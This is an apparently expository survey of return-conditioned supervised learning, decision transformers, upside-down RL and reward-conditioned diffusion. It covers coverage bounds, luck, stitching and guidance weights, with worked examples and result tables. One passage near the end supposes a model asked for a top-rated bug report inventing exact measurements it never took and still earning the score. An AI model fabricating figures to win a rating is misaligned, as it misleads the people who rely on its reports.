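Training can destroy a model's older abilities as well as the variety among its answers to one prompt. Lambert explains why supervised training can preserve those abilities less well than reinforcement learning, although one might expect the opposite from its forward KL. To cover the new target, supervised training has to take probability from elsewhere, often from what the model could do before. Reinforcement learning can shift the outputs it samples for the new task and leave the rest unchanged.

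*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) tests variety more directly. The researchers trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They kept the same target throughout, the base model conditioned on a correct proof, and varied the divergence through a parameter that runs from the forward direction to the reverse. Settings near the reverse end gave the highest chance that a single attempt would succeed. Settings near the forward end gave the highest chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed, and they beat all the earlier methods in the comparison on that measure. That measure matters more than single-attempt success for a hard theorem whose only workable proof is one the base model rarely finds. In their setup, forward training on samples from the base model alone is the same as fine-tuning on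 the proofs that passed, so the forward-end results are about the closest available evidence on conditional training with a pass/fail label.

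## When asking for a high return produces good decisions

A request for a high score works best when the model controls everything that affects the score. An agent in a game usually doesn't, because dice and opponents also affect the return. If the best recorded episodes owe their returns partly to luck, the model will copy the actions that came before the luck without being able to reproduce it. Researchers have worked out how much this can lower the return when the requested return occurs in the data. They have also found that the method can fail in environments without luck.

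### A bound on the shortfall

The main result comes from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022). An episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, so the return is at most $H$. A policy $\mu$ collected the data. The learner has unlimited data and a perfect network, so it learns exactly how often $\mu$ took action $a$ in state $s$ in episodes with return $g$:

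$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(g \mid s)}$$

This is the next-token form of Bayes' rule with actions in place of tokens. Let $f(s)$ be the target return given to the agent in state $s$. The theorem has three assumptions.

1. Return coverage: from every starting state $s_1$, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the old policy's episodes earn the requested return $f(s_1)$.
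2. Near-determinism: every action in every state has one usual result, consisting of a reward and a next state, and the chance of any other result is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Consistent targets: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

If $J$ is the average return the agent actually earns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

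The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from episodes in which the environment does something unusual. The chance of this over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H$, and such an episode loses at most the whole return, so this part is at most $\varepsilon H^2$.

The other part covers sequences of actions that would have missed the target even if the environment had behaved as usual. The probability of a sequence is a product of fractions like the one above, and each numerator cancels the next denominator, as in the calculation for tokens. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, what remains is zero for every sequence that misses the target, so the agent never chooses one. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0, each cancellation can be off by up to $\varepsilon(1/\alpha + 1)$. There are $H$ cancellations, and a miss lowers the return by at most $H$, which gives the rest of the bound.

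The bound contains $1/\alpha$ because the agent imitates only the episodes with the requested return. If one episode in 1,000 has that return and accidents are about as common, all of those episodes could be due to accidents. For episodes of 10 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1.2 if a tenth of the episodes earned the requested return. If only one in 1,000 did, the bound is about 100, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 10.

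Without randomness, any positive $\alpha$ is enough, and the agent earns exactly what the user requests. If the user requests the best achievable return for each starting state, the agent acts optimally. This requires the user to know that return, whereas learning methods based on estimated values do not.

### Copying lucky episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step problems to show that the bound can't be improved much. In one of them, the first action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The old policy chose each action half the time. Only 5% of its episodes have a return of 1, and in all of them it took the second action. An agent asked for 1, the training maximum, therefore takes the second action every time and gets 0.1 on average. It would have gotten 0.9 if asked for 0.9.

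A lower request doesn't always help. Suppose the first action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and both return 0 otherwise, but the old policy took the first action only 10% of the time. Each action produced half of the episodes that returned 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. Requesting 1 therefore makes the agent choose each action with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average, whereas always taking the first action would earn 0.9. The only lower return in the data is 0, and requesting it gives a worse result.

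Still, 0.5 is much better than the old policy's 0.18. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. If each episode either succeeds or fails, exactly imitating the actions in successful episodes can never lower the success rate. For a one-step problem, he also gives the exact gain. Let $Q(a)$ be the success rate of action $a$. Then

$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(a)}{\text{mean of } Q(a)}\right)^2$$

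with the mean and standard deviation taken over the old policy's actions. In longer episodes, the same quantity at each state is a lower bound on the relative gain from there. The gain is small if the old policy's choices made little difference. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the old policy takes them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. If the agent kept collecting new data and imitating its successes, it would need about 230 rounds to take the better action 99% of the time.

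This theorem is consistent with the example with the sure 0.9, where requesting 1 cut the average return from 0.5 to 0.1. If "success" means a return of exactly 1, the success rate doubled, from 5% to 10%, so the method improved what the user asked for, although the user should have asked for something else. Russo makes the same point about imitating only episodes whose return is above a threshold. A demanding threshold can make actions differ more in their success rates, which allows a larger improvement in the success rate, but the average return may not improve.

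*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that even a request for the best achievable average can fail. In its gambling problem, one action always pays 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data come from an agent that chose among the three actions at random, so a third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 came from that gamble. An agent asked for 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions are already exact.

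An agent can provably use the data to reach a goal reliably if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no information about how the environment responded to the actions. The average return of a way of playing meets this condition, but a win at dice does not, because wins contain more good rolls than usual.

Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each episode's return with the average return of a cluster of episodes. One network assigns episodes to clusters, while another tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. The first network learns to make clusters that reveal what the agent will do but don't help the second network predict the next state. In the gambling problem, a good clustering would group the episodes by action, regardless of their returns. ESPER then trains a decision transformer on episodes labeled with these averages. The bad gamble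 is now labeled −2.5, so asking for a return of 1 leads only to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared this with an ordinary decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that estimates the value of each action. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data came from a player who always played there. In a simplified version of the game 2048, the agent earned a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

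| | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's result for Connect Four is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, it could not average more than 0.2. As the theory predicts, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames in the game 2048 did not improve the decision transformer's results. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its training can be unstable because its two networks compete.

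### Too few good episodes

Even in an environment with no randomness, the data may have too few episodes with a useful return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the old policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, one action gives 0.5, and the old policy takes it half the time. Any other action permanently ends the rewards.

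To earn 3 on the better branch, the old policy has to make three rewarded choices in a row, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On the worse branch it has to make six, but the chance of doing so is 1 in 64. Most episodes with a return of 3 therefore took the worse branch, and a request for 3 sends the agent there too. The same is true of every whole-number return that the worse branch can reach, up to about half the length of the episode. Only a request for a higher return sends the agent to the better branch, and collecting one episode with such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or ten billion for episodes of 20 steps.

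Dynamic programming avoids this problem. It estimates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so the data only needs to include each useful action in each state. In this example, a few dozen episodes are enough for that. Dynamic programming can then find that repeating the rewarded action on the better branch would give the highest return, even if no recorded episode took that action there more than once.

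Return coverage also limits what a real network can learn. Let $L$ be the average KL divergence between the exact conditional policy and the trained one, and suppose that the exact policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the old policy did. The loss in average return from imperfect training is then at most

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $\alpha$ now has to hold in every state, not just at the start. Under some further assumptions, the part of this bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with its fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

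A related weakness is that return-conditioned learning can't in general do stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes. Suppose every episode that starts at A earns 0, and half of them pass through C, where they take the wrong turn. Episodes that start at B also pass through C, but they take the correct turn and earn 1. An agent starting at A could earn 1 by going to C and taking the correct turn. But no episode from A earned 1, so the exact formula is undefined for that request. If asked for 0, the agent goes to C half the time and then takes the wrong turn, because its target is still 0. Raising a decision transformer's target at C doesn't help, because its input shows that the episode began at A, and no such episode in the data took the correct turn.

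*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) fixes this by changing the labels. Working backwards from the last step, the method replaces each recorded return-to-go with the best return the agent could get by taking the recorded action and then following the best actions that the old policy sometimes took. In the example, the step from A to C gets a label of 1, although the episode earned 0. The new labels are exactly the values that dynamic programming would compute.

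### Experiments on coverage and stitching

A trained network can generalize between returns, so it might do better than the formula. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving on a plane towards a goal in the center. The data were 100 random walks of 400 steps each, with a drift to the top right. They labelled the walks using three reward functions and compared two return-conditioned methods with two based on dynamic programming. The return-conditioned methods were a decision transformer and RvS, a simpler network that reads only the current state and the target return.

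Both return-conditioned methods did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as the better of the two dynamic programming methods. They did worse when only the goal gave a reward. In the third version, the goal gave a reward of 1, but a ring around it gave −1 per step. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually lost more on the way than it gained there. Neither return-conditioned method achieved a positive return, even though the decision transformer was tried with six target returns from 0 to 300.

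To test stitching, the researchers added a wall to the same environment. In the easier dataset, some walks went up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely because its input included where each walk had started, and it kept going up. RvS also failed when the researchers added walks that went right from the start, so it had not really learned to stitch. In the easier dataset, it had apparently just followed the most common path until it reached states where the target was informative.

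Dynamic programming beat return-conditioned methods on most datasets in standard simulated-robot benchmarks, by a wide margin in mazes where the policy that collected the data had wandered. Return-conditioned methods did well on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. These data were good but covered few states, and one dynamic programming method became unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, dynamic programming caught up. Return-conditioned learning is therefore a sensible choice for a small set of good but imperfect demonstrations, as long as luck has little effect on the returns.

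### When retraining makes an agent worse

Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps collecting new episodes with the agent it has just trained. One might expect each round to improve on the last. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain why it may not. Suppose an agent receives different commands $c$ and follows a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, c)$. The learner pools all the episodes and relabels them with what the agent actually achieved. In effect, this does two things:

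$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c p(c \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, c), \qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, c) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s, a, c)$$

The first step averages the policies for all the commands. The second step favors actions with a high $Q$, the chance that an action fulfils the command. The new policy is always at least as good as the average policy, but it can be worse than the old policy for that command.

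*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An agent has one move and is told to reach either place 0 or place 1, with both commands equally likely. Each action leads to the place with the same number 60% of the time and to the other place otherwise. The best policy is always to take the action that matches the command, which succeeds 60% of the time.

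Suppose the agent starts with this policy, which takes each action half the time across the two commands. Of the episodes that ended in place 0, 60% began with action 0 and 40% with action 1, so the retrained agent takes the right action only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, a relative drop of 13%. Further rounds don't restore it, because the agent still takes each action half the time across the two commands. "Diverge" in the title therefore means failing to reach the best policy, and here the agent settles on a worse one after a single round.

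Štrupl and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever two commands require different actions in the same state and every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. Because chance outcomes keep $Q$ above zero for every action, the agent can follow the first command almost perfectly only if the average policy almost always chooses the action that command requires. The second command requires the average policy to favor a different action just as strongly, so the agent can't follow both almost perfectly. In a deterministic environment, $Q$ is zero for the wrong actions, so this conflict doesn't arise and the method converges.

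Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that the agent comes close to optimal behavior if the environment is close enough to deterministic. When the basic algorithm retrains indefinitely, the proof covers two special cases. One restricts which starting states and commands can occur, and the other requires the deterministic environment to have only one best policy. The result is consistent with the one-step failures above, where the requested return becomes rarer in the data as the randomness shrinks, so $\varepsilon/\alpha$ never gets small.

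Eysenbach and colleagues correct the averaging by training a second network on the same episodes without any commands. It learns $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$, and the new policy becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, c) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, c)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s, c)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy from ordinary relabelling. In the two-place example, the fraction is 1.2 for the right action and 0.8 for the wrong one. An agent that always takes the right action stays as it is, and an agent that begins by choosing at random takes the right action 99% of the time after 12 rounds.

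The full guarantee also requires a filter that lets the learner use an episode from one command to teach another only if the two policies would have produced it with nearly the same probability. With exact training and finitely many states, actions and commands, the agent then gets close to the best policy for every command, and a stricter filter brings it closer. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction made hardly any difference, with a median gain of 3%. The median gain was 149% after they skewed the actions in the data and 62% after they skewed the goals, so the problem had apparently been hard to see because the benchmarks were evenly balanced.

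A developer who wants only one outcome can avoid the averaging by always giving the same command when collecting new data. With exact updates, this approach is guaranteed to reach the best policy for that outcome.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. A model trained on these data isn't given the prize's location, so it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it then assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, because the chosen box always held the prize in the data. The true probability is still one half.

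An agent makes a mistake when it treats its own action as evidence about the world, even though it chose the action without knowing what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the agent should treat its own actions as interventions. It then updates its beliefs on what happened after the action, but not on the fact that it took the action.

They demonstrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by 3. But if the imitator also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, that multiplies the odds by 6, so they double after a loss. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that made this mistake settled on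 the wrong machine twice. Three that treated their actions as interventions all ended up playing the best one.

A requested return can mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose a model controls a thermostat but can't observe the weather, and its logs contain perfect returns only on mild days. If someone requests a perfect return, the model treats the request as evidence of a mild day and chooses the heater settings that suited mild days. But the request doesn't depend on the weather, so on a cold day those settings won't heat the house enough.

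An expert who knows the hidden facts could help avoid this by saying, during training, what to do in the situations the learner gets into. Recorded demonstrations can't supply those answers, so adding more of them isn't enough. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem. The effect is small if the agent's observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

### Texts, raters and replies

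Most of these proofs and experiments concern games and robots, so applying them to language models takes some inference. Russo points out that generating text is deterministic, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. If a program computes the score from the finished text, the score involves no luck either, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the lucky episodes above have no counterpart. A perfectly trained model should then get any score it is asked for, provided that some completion of that prompt could have earned it in the data.

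Coverage is still a problem. If a good proof takes ten unlikely steps in a row, hardly any proofs in the corpus will have the top score, and a real network will learn little about them. Partial credit could even recreate the two-branch example. If most proofs with half marks come from an easy approach that never leads to a full proof, asking for half marks will make the model likely to start with that approach.

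When people score the texts, the scores again depend partly on luck. Suppose all raters give a plain answer 4 out of 5, while a joke gets 5 from one rater in ten and 1 from the rest. If each text has one rating, a model asked for 5 should write the joke every time and score 1.4 on average. Averaging many ratings before labelling the text would remove most of the luck, much as ESPER does by averaging over a cluster. A reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, although its errors can depend on the text.

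Conversations reintroduce luck even if the scorer is perfectly consistent, because the model writes only its own side. Suppose an assistant receives an ambiguous request. If it guesses what the user meant, the conversation gets a 5 when the guess is right, which happens a third of the time, and a 1 otherwise. If it asks the user first, the conversation takes longer and gets a 4. Every conversation with a 5 contains a lucky guess, so a model asked for a 5 can be expected to always guess, and it will average 2.3 instead of 4. Asking for a 5 changes the probabilities of the model's words but not those of the user's replies, so the fractions in the token formula no longer cancel. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where decision transformers are likely to behave unexpectedly. The same reasoning applies to an agent that calls tools or runs code, because it doesn't control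 the results it gets.

Facts hidden from the model are a problem for text too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. A request for a high score could make this worse. The best-rated bug reports in a corpus might contain exact measurements, which their writers had usually made. A model asked for a top-rated report may write equally exact numbers without measuring anything, then reason from them. The report may well get the requested score unless the scorer checks the numbers.

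## Asking for a score at or above the training maximum: the mathematics

A user who wants the best possible text can request the top category, such as "good", if the labels are coarse. If the labels are numerical scores, the user can request the training maximum or a higher number. The user can also keep a label from training and raise the guidance weight, the exponent that strengthens the label's effect. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to all of these requests except the one for a score above the training maximum.

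The top category usually has plenty of examples, but the training maximum may have very few. In the five-text example, only D and E have the maximum score of 3, and a request for it should give D with probability 0.80 and E with probability 0.20. But a corpus of 100 texts will have only about five with that score. If it has exactly five, there is a 33% chance that they are all copies of D, in which case a model that matched the corpus perfectly would never write E. The return-coverage theorem penalizes rare returns because they may be due to luck, but rare scores are a problem even in this example, where the scores involve no luck, because the model has too few examples to learn from.

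### A request for 4

No text in the example scores 4, so $p(4 \mid x)$ is 0 for every text, and so is $p(4)$:

$$p(x \mid 4) = \frac{p(x) \times 0}{0}$$

The training loss has no term for a score that never occurs, so two networks with the same loss can answer this request differently.

Suppose two networks have both learned the posterior perfectly for scores 0 to 3. In the first, the odds of E against D are 1 to 4 whatever the request. In the second, they depend on the requested score $s$:

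$$\frac{q(E \mid s)}{q(D \mid s)} = \frac{1}{4} \times 16^{\,s-3}$$

At $s = 3$ the odds are again 1 to 4. At lower scores neither network writes D or E, so the formula has no effect. But if a user requests 4, the first network writes E 20% of the time and the second 80%.

The second network may have learned a real trend. If the texts are summaries, the better ones are generally shorter, and E is shorter than D, then it makes some sense to write E more often when the requested score rises. But E doesn't deserve a 4 in this example, because the program gives it a 3.

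A network could also write a text that isn't in the corpus, since real networks give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. Suppose that when asked for a score of 3, it writes some sixth text once in a million times. This has almost no effect on the training loss. If raising the requested score to 4 multiplies the odds of that text by ten million, the network will write it 91% of the time. The training loss would be the same whether the text was better than anything in the corpus or gibberish.

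### Unseen tokens and larger numbers

The result also depends on how the network receives the score. For a control token, the network looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns for that token. If the token for 4 never occurs in the training data, its embedding stays close to its random starting values, and the network's response to it is more or less arbitrary.

If the score enters the network as a quantity, the first layer multiplies it by learned weights, so raising the request from 3 to 4 changes the result by the same amount and in the same direction as raising it from 2 to 3. The network is therefore likely to continue some pattern from the lower scores, at least for a small step, although later layers can alter that pattern. Scores written in digits are an intermediate case. A language model has seen the digit 4 in other contexts and has probably learned that 4 is more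 than 3, but it may not apply this to scores.

### A setting where every request has an answer

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analyzed what happens as the requested score grows, under assumptions that prevent Bayes' rule from giving 0/0. Their theory concerns diffusion models, which produce images and other data by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In their setup, a developer fits a reward model to a small set of scored examples, uses it to label a large set of unscored ones, trains a conditional model on the newly labeled set and requests a score of $a$.

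The main theorem assumes the following:

1. Each example is a list of $D$ numbers, but all the examples lie in a flat subspace with only $d$ dimensions.
2. Within the subspace, the examples follow a normal distribution, and the reward increases in a straight line in one direction.
3. Outside the subspace, a penalty lowers the reward.
4. The scores contain normally distributed noise.

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so every requested reward has a posterior. In the simplest case, the examples vary equally in all directions, with a variance of 1. A million examples would then probably include none with a reward above 5, but a request for 10 would still have an exact posterior, centered just short of 10. With no examples near 10, that posterior depends on extrapolating with the straight-line assumption.

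Yuan and colleagues then split the shortfall, which is the requested score minus the average true reward $f^*$ of the generated examples, into three errors:

$$a - \mathbb{E}[f^*(x)] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1 + \mathcal{E}_2 + \mathcal{E}_3$$

- $\mathcal{E}_1$ is the reward model's error on examples of the requested kind. The reward model learned from ordinary examples, so the bound on its error grows as the request moves away from them.
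- $\mathcal{E}_2$ is the loss of reward within the subspace because the network has learned the posterior imperfectly.
- $\mathcal{E}_3$ is the average penalty for leaving the subspace.

If $n_1$ is the number of unscored examples, $\mathcal{E}_2$ is at most on the order of

$$\mathrm{shift}(a) \times \left(\frac{d^2D + D^2d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6} \times a$$

where $\mathrm{shift}(a)$ measures how much larger the network's error is at the requested score than on the training data. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many examples. When the developer knows how the examples vary within the subspace, $\mathrm{shift}(a)$ is at most on the order of $a$ or $d$, whichever is larger. For requests below $d$, the bound therefore grows in proportion to $a$. Above $d$ it grows with $a^2$, so doubling the request quadruples it.

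The switch to faster growth may come much earlier than $d$. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives $\sqrt{d}$, which Yuan and colleagues round up to $d$. With 16 dimensions, the faster growth would start at around 4 instead of 16. The smaller figure makes geometric sense because a typical point from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions is already about $\sqrt{d}$ from the center, so requests well below $\sqrt{d}$ barely take the generated examples farther out than ordinary ones. These growth rates are upper bounds, and the actual errors may grow more slowly.

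*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) extends the theory to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, with almost the same bound. It also proves that, with enough unscored data and little drift out of the subspace, requesting a suitable score slightly above the average of the scored examples yields new examples that are, with high probability, at least as good on average. This does not guarantee that the new examples will beat the best scored one.

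In a simulation with $D = 64$ and $d = 16$, the average reward at first rose almost in step with the requested reward, then fell because the generated points were leaving the subspace and the network was working far from its training data. A diffusion model controlling a simulated hopping robot also did worse once the requested reward passed 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the method on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. As the true reward they used an image classifier with a random final layer, which turned out to favor colorful natural scenes. They trained another network to predict this reward and used it to steer the images towards scores from 1 to 16. Requesting higher scores led to higher predicted rewards, but the gap between the predicted and true rewards widened. The images became more vivid and their quality fell.

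*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drops the subspace, the straight line and the separate reward model. Its bound on the shortfall is the network's general estimation error multiplied by a factor for how much worse the network does at the requested score. The paper assumes that a smooth posterior exists at that score, so the theorem doesn't apply to a request for 4 in the five-text example. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) concludes that the right score to request in practice depends on what the data cover.

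The straight-line assumption is the hardest to carry over to text. More politeness may improve a rude email, but after a certain point it makes the email worse.

### Predicting the return instead of reading it

A network that receives the return as an input can fail to use information in the low-return data. Ding, Che and colleagues (2023) found in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* that such networks tend to treat each return as an unrelated task. In their example, half of all episodes with a return of 1 should begin with a move up. But the data contain only three episodes with that return, and none of them begins that way, which has a one in eight chance of happening. A network that learns each return separately will never move up when asked for a return of 1, however many episodes it has with a return of 0.

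They therefore learn the two factors in Bayes' rule separately:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\beta(R \mid s, a)$$

One network learns how often the old policy $\beta$ took each action $a$ in state $s$. Another learns the probability of each return $R$ after each action, using every episode, including the bad ones. These probabilities must add up to 1 for each action, so evidence that an action leads to a return of 0 also counts against its leading to a return of 1. With unlimited data and perfect networks, the product of the two networks' outputs would be the same posterior as before. It would also have the same gap, because the second network should assign probability 0 to a return that never occurs.

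To avoid that gap, the program chooses a new request in every state. It finds the highest return that the model gives at least a probability $\delta$ of being reached or exceeded, and conditions on reaching at least that return. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is close to a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option.

Ding and colleagues prove that over $N$ steps the KL divergence from the old policy is at most $N \log(1/\delta)$. Their theorem also states that the average return is never lower than the old policy's, but this can fail when returns depend on luck. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, setting $\delta = 0.05$ makes the threshold 1, so the agent always gambles and its average return drops from 0.5 to 0.1. At $\delta = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.9, and the average return rises to 0.83.

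The method averaged 83.2 on nine standard datasets from simulated robots, compared with 74.7 for the decision transformer, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is a well-trained agent. Ding and colleagues tested the method's separate parts on a walking robot. The three datasets for this robot came from a mediocre agent's whole training history, that agent's final version, and a mixture of mediocre and expert episodes.

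| | Training history | Mediocre agent | Mixed with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always request the training maximum | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| Subtract rewards as they arrive | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| Choose a return with δ = 0.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |
| Ordinary network with the return as an input | 67.1 | 75.4 | 109.1 |

The choice of requested return mattered most where good episodes were scarce, and hardly at all once the data included expert episodes. Requests typically started at a moderate 250 to 300 and increased once the robot was walking. Most of the recorded episodes, including the bad ones, passed through the state of standing still at the start, so a very high return is unlikely from there.

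### Drawing the request from the model's own predictions

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network to play 41 Atari video games. A good return in one game may be hopeless or trivial in another, so they let the network help choose its own requests. Before each action, it predicts a distribution over the returns still to come. The program then draws the request $R$ with probability proportional to

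$$p(R \mid \text{history}) \times \exp\left(10 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Returns range from −20 to 100, and each whole number has its own token, so the network has no token for 101. The formula is the mixture of requests from the discussion of tilted distributions, with $\beta = 12$, applied again before every action.

If the network assigns probability 0.9 to a return of 20 and 0.1 to a return of 80, the program picks 80 as the target about 94% of the time. If the network assigns almost all the probability to 20 and one in a million to 100, the program picks 100 less than 0.1% of the time. Because the range of returns is limited, the tilt can raise the odds of one return against another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million return can't become the likely pick as it can when scores are open-ended.

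The method beat plain imitation of the recorded players in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, the agent's three best episodes also beat the best score in the training data, although the agent never requested a return outside the normal range. It may have done this by aiming for the upper end of what seemed achievable more consistently than any recorded player had. Luck may also have helped, since only the three best episodes counted.

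The same exponential isn't right for every game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) replaces it with a distribution estimated from each game's data. In Amidar, the estimated link between return and expert play looks more like a bell curve than a rising exponential.

*Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a language model that plays text adventures. Before each command, the model predicts the return still to come as a number from 0 to 100, written as ordinary text. The program picks the number $g$ that maximizes $P(g \mid \text{text so far})\,e^{\alpha g}$. To get training data, the researchers followed a winning walkthrough part of the way and then took 100 random steps. For each game, at most five of the 1,005 recorded runs reached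 the full score.

With $\alpha = 0$, the program requested the most likely return, which was usually mediocre, and the agent played at that level. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 helped slightly, but the results were unstable. With $\alpha$ at 10 or 20, the agent did about as well as one that was told each game's maximum score, so choosing the request this way removed the need to know the maximum.

They also tried labelling every step with the final score of the run, which is closer to how a developer would score a whole text. The agent then averaged 36.6% of the maximum score, compared with 26.7% when each step was labelled with the return still to come. Nearly all the difference comes from one game, *Enchanter*. On the other four games, both kinds of label averaged about 31%.

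### Raising the guidance weight

Guidance makes a familiar label count for more. For a text with the label "good", it changes the distribution to

$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)^w$$

where $w$ is the guidance weight. A weight of 0 gives the base distribution and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Suppose three texts are equally common, and raters would call them good with chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

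| Chance of "good" | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The average chance of a "good" label rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and then to 0.84. It can't rise above 0.9, because guidance only shifts probability among texts the model could already write. A weight of 3 has the same effect as conditioning on three independent raters all calling the text good. Guidance can therefore condition on stronger evidence of quality than any single training label provides, while using only labels the network was trained on.

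Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that guidance improves an agent's policy under fairly general conditions. Their new policy is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f(A)^w$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the old policy and $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better an action is on average than the old policy's usual choice. If $f$ is bounded, never negative and never decreases as $A$ increases, the new policy earns at least as much on average as the old one for every weight from 0 upwards.

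The proof uses the fact that weighting a set of numbers by a function that increases with them can't lower their average. In each state, the new policy puts more weight on actions with higher values, so the average value of the action it chooses doesn't fall. A standard theorem then extends this from single states to whole episodes. If $f(A) = e^A$, the new policy in each state is the tilted distribution for that state, with $\beta = 1/w$.

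The theorem's conditions aren't met in the choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble on 1, because the action with the lower average has the higher chance of the label "return of 1". The theorem also doesn't imply that a weight of 3 will beat a weight of 1 over whole episodes, since it compares each new policy only with the old one.

To use guidance, Frans and colleagues hide the label in a tenth of the training examples, so that the same network can run with or without it. At each step of generation, the program runs the network both ways and adds $w$ times the output computed with the label to $1 - w$ times the output computed without it. A developer can try several values of $w$ without retraining, whereas KL-penalized reinforcement learning normally needs a new training run for each value of $\beta$.

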